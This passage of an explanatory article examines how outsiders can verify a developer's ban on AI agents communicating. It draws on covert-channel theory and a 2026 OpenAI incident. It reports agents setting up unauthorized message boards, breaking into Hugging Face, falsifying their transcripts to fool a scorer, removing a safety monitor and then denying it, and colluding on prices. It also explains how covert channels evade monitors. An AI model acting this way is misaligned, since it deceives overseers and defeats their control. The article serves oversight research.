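# Verifying a developer's ban on communication between AI agents

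## What is a ban on communication between AI agents, and who needs to check it?

A ban on communication between AI agents is a rule, set by the company that builds an AI model, that running copies of the model may not pass information to one another, or may do so only through certain routes. People outside the company may rely on this rule, such as a firm whose agent bargains with a competitor's agent, a researcher reading a test score, or a regulator. Most of them never see the machines the agents run on. The subject drew wide attention in August 2026, when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board (Hawthorne, *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, 2026).

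### Agents and the channels between them

An AI model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it gives it tools. The model writes a request, say to open a file or fetch a web page, and the program carries it out and feeds the result back as more text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop can go on for hours. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes agents as systems that take a high-level goal, plan their own way to it, and deal with digital services and other agents for long stretches without a person stepping in. Each running instance counts as one agent, so a thousand copies of the same model working on a thousand tasks are a thousand agents.

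The developer is the company that builds the model and sets the rule. The operator runs the agent for some purpose and may be someone else, such as a retailer that rents a model to answer its customers. An outside party is anyone who has to judge the rule without running the system, including users, business counterparties, auditors, regulators and rival developers.

Agents can exchange information in ways other than sending messages, but a messaging tool is the most obvious one. One setting in OpenAI's programming interface lets a "root" agent start a tree of subagents, which coordinate by messaging and waiting for one another. Agents from different companies need a common protocol, meaning an agreed format for finding and addressing each other. The Information gives Google's Agent2Agent and Cisco's AGNTCY as examples, and contrasts them with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which mainly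 connects agents to sources of data.

Shared files will also do. The blogger snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, gave agents one common folder, tools to list, read and write files in it, and no task. They soon worked out that they were sharing a space. (The instructions had invited them to leave observations and questions in the folder, so the experiment shows how little equipment agents need, and rather less about whether they would seek each other out.)

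A website can serve the same purpose as the folder. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that outside researchers found some 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, left by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write on it. Agents can also communicate without running at the same time. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, separate runs turned a public code repository into a "message board" whose contents later agents used. A person can also be the channel. kody.exchange's *Stop copy-pasting between your AI agents* promotes chatrooms for agents as a replacement for people who now relay the text by hand.

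A channel is anything that one agent can change and another can read. This definition is deliberately broad and includes covert channels, which carry information even though nobody designed them to. A sanctioned channel is one that the developer provides and permits for messages.

### Why forbid it

One reason is that communication can spoil a test. If agents can look up what other agents found, an evaluator who thinks she is scoring isolated agents is no longer measuring what one agent can do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Agents working alone found 21 while producing 6.5 million.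 This comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because the lone agents were told to look in the core code and about half of the forum's finds lay outside it. Inside the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But they had only 12 finds in common.

Collusion is another worry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean unwanted cooperation in competitive settings such as markets. If two competing shops each have an agent set their prices, their customers have an interest in the agents not talking to each other. Anthropic tested for collusion with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same good compete on price and each has reason to undercut the rest. Three to eight agents played, all with the same costs and each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost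 immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3.

Then the researchers removed every direct channel, and the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through the public listings board. The board is a channel by the definition above, because one agent posts a price on it and another reads it. A ban on messages alone would therefore not have stopped the collusion, and extending the ban to the board would have closed the market. A communication ban is at best part of a remedy for this kind of collusion.

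The remaining reason is that attacks can spread between agents. SIPRI warns that attackers may use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, to extract sensitive information. It also warns that they may exploit the links between agents to spread viruses and disinformation. If one agent can write to another, an instruction planted with the first can reach the second.

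Instead of cutting the link, a developer can teach agents not to take orders from each other. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says they should treat instructions that arrive in a tool's output, a document or a subagent's report as information, not as orders. Models vary a good deal in how well they apply this sort of scepticism. In a related experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The experiment tested false facts, not injected instructions, so it is only weak evidence of how the same models would handle the latter. Still, an operator using one of the weaker models has some reason to prefer no link at all.

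Bans also have drawbacks. Agents that can talk to each other can specialize and divide work, which is why developers sell the feature. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, Google DeepMind researchers argue that taking away legitimate channels only pushes agents toward unmonitored ones.

### Five forms of the ban

"Our agents may not communicate" can describe five quite different arrangements.

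The ban may be an instruction in the text the model reads before it starts work. Such an instruction binds the model only to the extent that the model understands it as intended and gives it priority. Operators and users also give instructions, and these may conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a framework for deciding which ones apply, called the Chain of Command. A model may also misunderstand the instruction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports on an agent that had an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent decided that this covered automatic safety alerts as well, and suppressed them. It applied the ban more broadly than anyone intended, and presumably an agent could also apply one too narrowly.

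Training shapes how every copy of the model tends to behave, whoever operates it, and doesn't depend on an operator remembering to switch it on. But it produces only a tendency, and developers don't claim more than that. Anthropic, for example, concedes that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals. An outside party can test a tendency by sampling the model's behavior, but this doesn't establish what the model does in situations nobody sampled.

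A software setting that turns off messaging between agents restricts only the messaging tool. OpenAI's interface has such a setting, and a newer version also caps how many subagents can run at once, according to OpenAI's documentation. When messaging is off, one agent has no built-in way to message another, but agents that share a folder can still write to each other there. Whoever controls the setting can also turn messaging back on.

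Network isolation limits which other computers a machine can reach. Developers commonly run agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the agents' actions and restrict their effect on the outside world. Unlike an instruction, a working barrier does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But agents often need services outside the sandbox, such as a store of software packages to install, and any service that several sandboxes can both write to and read from is a channel between them.

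Lastly, the ban may be a promise, made in public or in a contract. A promise binds the company but has no effect on the agent. It is the only one of these arrangements that a developer addresses to outsiders. Instructions, training, settings and network rules are internal to someone's systems, and outsiders usually learn about them from the company whose conduct is in question.

### Observable, verifiable, enforceable

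A ban is observable if a breach leaves evidence that an outsider can see. It is verifiable if an outsider can establish that the developer and its agents are complying, and enforceable if something blocks a breach or someone punishes it. A ban can have one of these properties and lack the others.

The breach on the German wiki was observable because the posts were on a public site, where researchers came across them. That doesn't make the rule verifiable. A single discovered message shows that agents broke the rule, but a search of the public web that finds nothing is only weak evidence that they followed it, because many channels are not public. Network isolation can be enforceable without being observable or verifiable, because the barrier can block traffic even if outsiders can't tell whether it is there.

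Messages between agents can be unreadable to users even on a permitted channel. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI's coding agent began encrypting the tasks it hands to subagents, so users see an unreadable string in the session history instead of the task description. They can tell that a message was sent but not what it said, so they cannot check whether the agents are following a rule that allows only messages about the task.

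Agents can also look as if they had conferred when they had not, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction, with no guidance on subject, several agents in several different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Discussion within a run cannot explain a match between runs. Identical answers or prices are therefore weaker evidence of a secret channel than they would be among people, and an outsider who wants to prove a breach generally needs the messages themselves.

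Courts can sometimes get agents' notes. Steptoe points out that the US rules on what a party to a lawsuit must hand over apply to these notes as they do to any other record. This makes a court an outside party with unusual powers, but it can use them only after someone has sued, and only on records that still exist.

### Three cases that call for different evidence

Suppose first that the developer is honest and its agents obey the ban. The developer still needs a way to show this to an outside party, who needs evidence that the ban covers the agents in question and that the records it sees are complete. A dishonest developer may be able to fake most of what an honest one can offer, which gives the honest developer a reason to want outside checks.

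A developer may be honest while its agents disobey the ban. Its assurances are then weak evidence, because it doesn't know what its agents are doing. This is a realistic case. OpenAI has described a model built for long tasks that, when it reached the limits of its sandbox, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it, where earlier models would stop and return to the user. Asking the agents wouldn't settle the matter either. The Straits Times reports a second incident, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and later wrongly claimed that it had not. Checking the ban therefore requires a record of the agents' conduct that the agents cannot alter. The developer wants that record as much as the outsider does, so it can be expected to help.

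The hardest case is a developer that breaks its own rule. It might allow messaging in a run where that is useful while still announcing the ban. The developer controls the settings, the machines and the logs, so a record that protects against disobedient agents does not protect against the developer. An outside party needs evidence that the developer could not secretly alter, and nearly every proposal for producing it uses the same two tools from cryptography.

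A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula produces from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. For example, ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, prints the hash of its stored copy in *OpenAI · Usage Policies* (2026), so anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

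A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the keyholder signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true.

Once a developer has given an auditor the hash of a log, it cannot swap the log without the auditor noticing, but it may have left things out of the log before computing the hash.

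### What developers have published

Published bans on communication between AI agents are hard to find. Developers more often describe how their agents should communicate. Anthropic expects its general-access Claude models to direct subagents and to negotiate with other agents, possibly other copies of Claude, on behalf of different people. It also allows operators to restrict what Claude does by default, so an operator could impose its own ban. When SIPRI surveyed the field, there was no common way to test rules that span several developers, and no framework required or enabled laboratories to evaluate how their agents behave with one another's.

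The clearest published rule appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), which explains how the company's agents broke it. According to the document, agents in most training and evaluation settings are "meant to remain isolated from one another", but for some fraction of samples OpenAI enables features that let them delegate work and communicate. The rule covers only OpenAI's internal runs, not the agents its customers use. It states an intention and gives no customer or regulator a right to check.

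## What did the OpenAI incident of 2026 show about an isolation rule?

OpenAI's agents broke the isolation rule on and off for ten weeks before the public heard about it. The largest breach came in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

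This was an internal test with no customers using the agents. OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that the company never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI has since found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of its commercial products, but that experiment did not measure messages between agents. The incident therefore gives no usable estimate of how often customers' agents contact one another. It is better evidence about detection. OpenAI owned the machines, ran the agents and kept the logs, while an outside party would normally have much less information.

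Most of the agents that used the board were stuck on their tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to use the board. This makes it harder to check a ban by sampling, because an inspector who gave the same agents short, solvable tasks would probably have seen very few breaches.

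It is also unclear what the agents knew about the rule, including whether anyone had told them not to communicate with each other. The sandboxes had a network barrier, but agents could reach an internal service to install software, and they used that service to exchange messages. They first did so in May, without exploiting any vulnerability. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt. In their summary of the prompts, Wijk and colleagues describe a clear instruction to use only one intended vulnerability, but mention no instruction about other agents.

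### Ten weeks from first message to disclosure

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run posted the first message, asking for a missing file | None described |
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | None described |
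| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic knocked the service offline | Responders opened a security incident on July 5, found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| July 7–8 | Cyber evaluations resumed, and agents had a new board about a day later | None described |
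| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | None described |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on July 19, linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

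The three alerts concerned network scanning, an outage and account activity; none was about communication between agents. Responders found the message board only because they were investigating something else. OpenAI had an isolation rule but apparently no alert for when agents broke it.

Finding the board didn't help much either. Staff knew about it in late May and again in late June, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. The people who saw the evidence presumably thought it was a curiosity or a problem with one test. The July repairs closed the security holes that responders had found, but many agents could still reach the same service.

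The agents did not report one another. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some decided reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Until July, an outsider could have seen almost nothing. Hugging Face then had good evidence of an intrusion, but connecting it to agents that were supposed to be isolated required OpenAI's own records. The breach was observable from inside the company for about eight weeks before anyone outside could have known of it.

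### Six days of outside checking

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. Nearly all the data dated from July 7 or later (Forlini gives July 7 to 13 as the whole scope). The investigation did not cover the message boards of May, the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards,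 or its handling of the incident. Someone checking whether a developer keeps an isolation rule would first ask how long its agents had been breaking the rule and who knew, but only OpenAI has given a detailed account of either point.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The storage area that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. The investigators had a copy of only about 1.2 million, those with a prefix that agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of files, and when the investigators pieced the entries together, they had the 70,000 or so messages and files. They examined the other 18.8 million entries only in collaboration with an OpenAI researcher, and concluded that those did not look like deliberate communication. Their other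 main source was the transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

### How more data changed the findings

By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not tell how much was missing. During the second visit, they measured this by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then ran a larger version of the same check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

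The investigators had earlier offered OpenAI a choice between handing over broader data and publishing with the gaps clearly stated. OpenAI chose to publish because collecting more data would take too long. After the tracing exercise, it reversed that decision and collected 1,196 transcripts using a much simpler search, for any agent in the period whose record mentioned the main board. This brought the total to about 1,300.

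The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, which left one untraced. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimated that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of that activity. The sample is small, however. With 99 messages attributed, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to just under 100%, so "well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess, but the true figure could be slightly below 95%.

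The new transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which the earlier search for deception had missed. They also found that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. If they had published the August 7 draft, readers would have had a less accurate account of the incident and no warning about the falsified entries.

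The tracing method works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events, so a gap in one can be found by comparing it with the other. This offers some protection against a dishonest developer. If OpenAI had withheld some agents' transcripts, the board would have contained messages that matched no transcript, and OpenAI would have had to remove those messages too to hide the omission.

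The method cannot find what is missing from both records. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for the main board or for signs of the intrusion, so both searches could have missed an agent that used another channel and took no part in the intrusion. Agents also exchanged information elsewhere on the same internal service, through an outside file-sharing service, and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the internal service. Wijk and colleagues say this is consistent with their own understanding, but that they did not check it carefully. They saw few if any transcripts from the tens of thousands of agents that never used the main board.

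The board's own record may also be missing messages. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the service and could probably have deleted messages. The investigators think deletions probably didn't change the copy much, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the days when deleting messages would have been easiest.

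### AI analysts and the right to redact

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people can read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analyst agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

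Wijk and colleagues did not catch an AI analyst lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if one had. Copies of the same model had just cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was not allowed, which made the model a poor choice to audit a communication ban. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help, and they are probably right. Adding a second model from a different company would have made the analysts' errors less likely to favor the agents' interests.

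OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, where the private version had more than a hundred, and it removed parts of some calculations. One of these calculations estimates that agents lost 3–4% of their activity on the board when their sandboxes reset, and readers cannot recompute the figure from what remains. As a safeguard, the investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is easy to do and rather clever, because readers can learn whether the missing material matters from someone who has seen it, although they have to trust that person.

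The investigators themselves raise the question of how far to trust them. They write that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure exists only because a developer can decline to invite them, and an auditor with a right of access would feel less of it.

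### Do the false entries contradict OpenAI?

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of tool calls. These records show a different command from the one the machine ran, or output that the command did not produce. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents wanted to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating.

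OpenAI's report says that models tried to manipulate tool records, but that none of the observed attempts "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." This seems more reassuring, but it can't be right if the graders or monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators.

The two accounts are consistent about graders. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no scorer that read transcripts, so there was no such grader to mislead. Whether the accounts are consistent about monitors depends on a fact that neither report contains. OpenAI may keep a separate log for its monitors that the agents can't reach, in which case both statements are true. Or OpenAI's sentence may be about attempts to erase earlier entries, which the investigators never saw succeed either. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming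 its claims was outside their scope.

So the statements do not strictly conflict, but OpenAI's assurance doesn't cover the transcripts it gave to outsiders, which are what an auditor has to work with. If an entry can show a harmless command in place of the one that ran, an auditor who reads only the listed commands could miss a message. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none. They add that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript, but they would then have expected to find some intermediate cases, which they did not.

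### The behavior was already there in training

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. It found that agents used improvised channels even when they had no permitted tool for communicating. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training sometimes reinforced the behavior by rewarding it.

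OpenAI believes that this came from training with its official collaboration tool, in which agents do better by working together. If that's correct, a developer that trains agents to cooperate through an approved channel should expect some of them to look for another when that one is switched off. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company's own review, and the outside investigation did not cover training. Part of it has some support from the investigators' interviews, in which several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

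Wijk and colleagues also mention incidents in which other companies' agents improvised message boards, and cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Those disclosures show that agents have got out of other developers' test environments too, but a break-in alone is not evidence that agents communicated with each other.

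### OpenAI's remedies, and an untested claim

OpenAI has announced changes to its monitoring, training, incident response, and the security of its research systems. Several of these changes bear directly on isolation. The company is restricting or replacing the shared services that agents in high-risk runs can still reach, which addresses the kind of channel the agents in the incident used. It is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It is also drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, which will include unauthorized coordination between agents.

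OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may well be true, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but the company describes no test of the claim. A convincing test would be to run the monitor over the July transcripts, mixed with many ordinary ones, and report when it first raised an alarm and how many false alarms it raised. OpenAI did run a different safeguard, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, on some transcripts from the incident. It found that this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

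The claim is also about the attack on Hugging Face, which came after the breach of the isolation rule. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted the first message on the rebuilt service about 60 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm "more than a day" before the attack could therefore have come as much as 36 hours after agents began to communicate. That would be early enough to prevent the attack, but too late for anyone who needed the agents to stay isolated, such as an evaluator who wanted to score them separately.

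An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June a tool raised an alert, responders found the message board, and the run continued. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on June 27, they would probably have stopped the run two weeks before the attack.

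## Can anyone prove that no information was passed?

A log of the agents' actions cannot prove that no information was passed, even if the log is complete and accurate. A proof has to come from the design of the system the agents run on, and researchers have produced such proofs only for small systems under strict assumptions. The reasons come from computer security, where people were working on this problem about fifty years before there were AI agents to isolate.

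### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and who wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see bad results if the program does its job badly, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data. Anyone who relies on a developer's communication ban is in much the same position.

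Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can open later. Others use things that few people think of as communication. The owner gets a copy of the bill for the program's work, so the amount can carry information. (The pricing agents in Anthropic's experiment did something similar when they colluded through the prices they had to post anyway.) A program can also change the speed of the whole computer by varying how hard it works, and another program can detect the change. Lampson coined the term "covert channel" for routes like this last one.

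Lampson then looked for rules that would stop the leaks. The simplest is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He thought this "quite impractical", because even reading a file involves the operating system. A more workable rule lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or are trusted not to leak. The software service that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages was neither confined nor trustworthy.

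A trusted program has to block every possible leak, so somebody has to list them all. Lampson doubted there was any "rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the goal without listing any channels, using a condition called noninterference. In the plain version from SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees.

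To write this for two agents, A and B, let w be any sequence of actions that the two might take, and let w∖A be the same sequence with all of A's actions deleted. Let V(w) be everything B sees. Then A does not interfere with B if

V(w) = V(w∖A) for every possible w.

Suppose that A and B work on one computer with 10 gigabytes of free disk space. B cannot open A's files, but it can check how much space is left. If A saves a one-gigabyte file, B sees 9 gigabytes free. Without A's action, B would see 10. Because these differ, A interferes with B, even though A sent no message and B read no file. If the computer instead gives each agent a fixed 5 gigabytes of its own and reports only that allowance, B sees the same number whatever A does, so A cannot pass information to B this way.

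The formula covers one direction only. A ban on all communication also needs the same condition with A and B swapped.

The definition sensibly does not count similar thinking as interference. Several of Anthropic's story-writing agents, for example, chose the same title without conferring. If deleting one agent's actions would have left the others' titles unchanged, that agent did not interfere with them. But the definition is strict, because it counts any influence, even a slight delay that no one would call a message.

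Goguen and Meseguer assumed a deterministic system, one that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Networks of real computers don't. A later version, generalized noninterference, requires only that anything B might see in one run would still be possible if A acted as it did in any other run. But suppose B sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability when A is idle, and a 1 with 99% probability when A is busy. Both numbers are possible in both cases, so the system passes, but B can make a very good guess about whether A is busy. A developer that claims to have proved noninterference should therefore state which version it proved.

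### What one log can establish

On the computer described earlier, A and B share a disk. A saves a one-gigabyte file, and when B checks how much space is free, it sees 9 gigabytes. A second computer gives B a fixed allowance and always shows it 9 gigabytes, whatever A does. If A saves the same file there and B checks its space, the two computers' logs are identical. B's number depended on A's action only on the shared disk, but nobody could tell this from the logs, because they don't record what B would have seen if A had done nothing.

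In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider turned this kind of observation into a general result. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that each run keeps or breaks by itself. It also has to decide from the steps so far, so any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

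Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each one forbids some definite bad event. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send. The rule "information must not flow from A to B" is not a safety property, because whether it holds in one run depends on what happens in other possible runs. No monitor of this type can enforce exactly that rule.

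*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave rules like noninterference their name. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, whereas an ordinary property is a condition on each run separately. More logs help somewhat. If two runs of a deterministic system differ only in A's actions and B sees different things, the system breaks noninterference. Some practical tests rely on such comparisons, for example planting a secret with one agent and looking for it in another, or recomputing an agent's outputs from its recorded inputs. But a thousand matching pairs don't prove that the next pair will match.

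Restricting what a system can do can also make it violate a hyperproperty that it used to satisfy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs a 0, a 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it breaks the rule, even though it does nothing that the old version could not have done. A ban on a specific event would still hold after the restriction. A developer that has proved noninterference for one version of its platform therefore can't assume that the proof covers a more limited version.

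### Banning messages and banning information flow

A promise that "no message crosses these listed interfaces" is different from a promise that "no information passes between these agents." A monitor can check the first if it covers every interface on the list and sees everything that crosses them, but nobody can verify the second from a log.

A developer can try to get the broader guarantee by enforcing a stricter rule that implies it. Schneider notes that monitors claimed to prevent information flow work this way. For instance, a developer might forbid B to read anything that A could have affected, but the monitor would then also block much harmless activity, such as B installing a package from a store that A has used. At the extreme, a rule that allows no runs at all would also provide the guarantee.

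Monitoring gets harder when agents may use an interface for some purposes and not for others. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for builders and evaluators of secure operating systems, explains why even a known covert channel is hard to audit. The same request to the operating system can be innocent or part of a signal, depending on the circumstances. An auditor generally can't recover what a program leaked, because the program may have encrypted it first, and can't reliably tell a leak from random noise. Permitted conversation between agents is hard to audit for similar reasons, since ordinary-looking text can carry a hidden message.

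None of this excuses OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from using a message board on its own service. A rule that no agent may read what another agent wrote there is a safety property, and a monitor could have enforced it. The theory explains why a developer that enforces such a rule should promise only that its agents did not read each other's messages on the board, not that they exchanged no information.

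### How much a slow channel carries

If a developer can't rule out every channel, it can still ask how much information the remaining ones could carry. Lampson suggested bounding that amount as a less demanding alternative to closing covert channels completely.

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which information can get through it reliably, using the best possible code. Suppose two agents share a resource that lets one send the other a single bit, a yes or a no, every minute. If every bit arrives correctly, the capacity is 1,440 bits a day.

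Now suppose that each bit has a 10% chance of arriving flipped, and the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong. The agents have to spend some of their bits on correcting errors. Information theory gives the capacity per bit sent, for an error rate p, as

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469, so each transmission carries at most 0.531 bits. The daily limit is about 765 bits, or about 95 characters of plain text.

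Adding noise is a popular remedy, but it takes a lot of noise to reduce the capacity enough. At a 40% error rate, the agents could still pass about 42 bits a day. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the received bits are no better than random guesses. Lampson similarly argued that when programs signal through a computer's speed, a suitable code will get the information through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

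These figures are upper limits for two sides that have already agreed on a code. A spy who writes both programs can choose the code in advance. Isolated agents would have to settle on one without talking, which should be a serious obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one for copies of the same model.

An auditor should still use the higher figure. The National Computer Security Center tells analysts to ignore noise when they compute capacity, because noise depends on how busy the machine is. Channels can also add up: if a thousand agents each had a separate one-bit-a-minute channel to the same reader, together they could send it 1.44 million bits a day, enough for a short book.

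### Why security standards settled for a limit

In the 1980s the US Defense Department published criteria for judging whether a computer was fit to hold secrets. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, treats a covert channel's rate as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits a second, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit a second in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

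Some leaks were tolerated because the channels were so deep in a system's design that removing them would have slowed it down for everyone. Dividing memory permanently between users, for example, closes one kind of channel but wastes whatever memory a user leaves idle. Other remedies had less effect on performance. On one VAX computer, making it harder for programs to measure time precisely reduced performance by only 5–6%. Without such measures, the leaks could be quite large. The National Computer Security Center calculated that one channel in an operating system called Secure Xenix could carry about 48 bits a second.

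The Center also conceded that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit a second. It argued that the right limit depends on the secret. A leak of 10,000 bits a second might be acceptable on a computer that processes thousands of satellite images, since a single image would take over three minutes to leak. But a 64-bit encryption key would leak through a channel of 0.1 bits a second in under 11 minutes. If the key has to stay secret for an eight-hour session, the limit should be about 0.002 bits a second.

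The same reasoning works for agents. One bit a minute is about 0.017 bits a second, a sixth of the rate at which the Defense Department wanted the ability to audit. At one bit a minute, sending the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's main board would have taken more than a century, even if they had averaged only 100 characters. A cap on capacity could therefore have prevented the agents from dividing up work and sharing files as they did.

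A capacity limit would do very little against collusion on prices. Two sellers' agents may need only one bit per round to coordinate, meaning "raise" or "hold". An agent can pass on the answer to a four-option test question in two bits. No limit that leaves the system usable is likely to stop messages this short, so a developer that quotes a limit should also name the harm it is meant to prevent.

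### Systems with a proof of isolation

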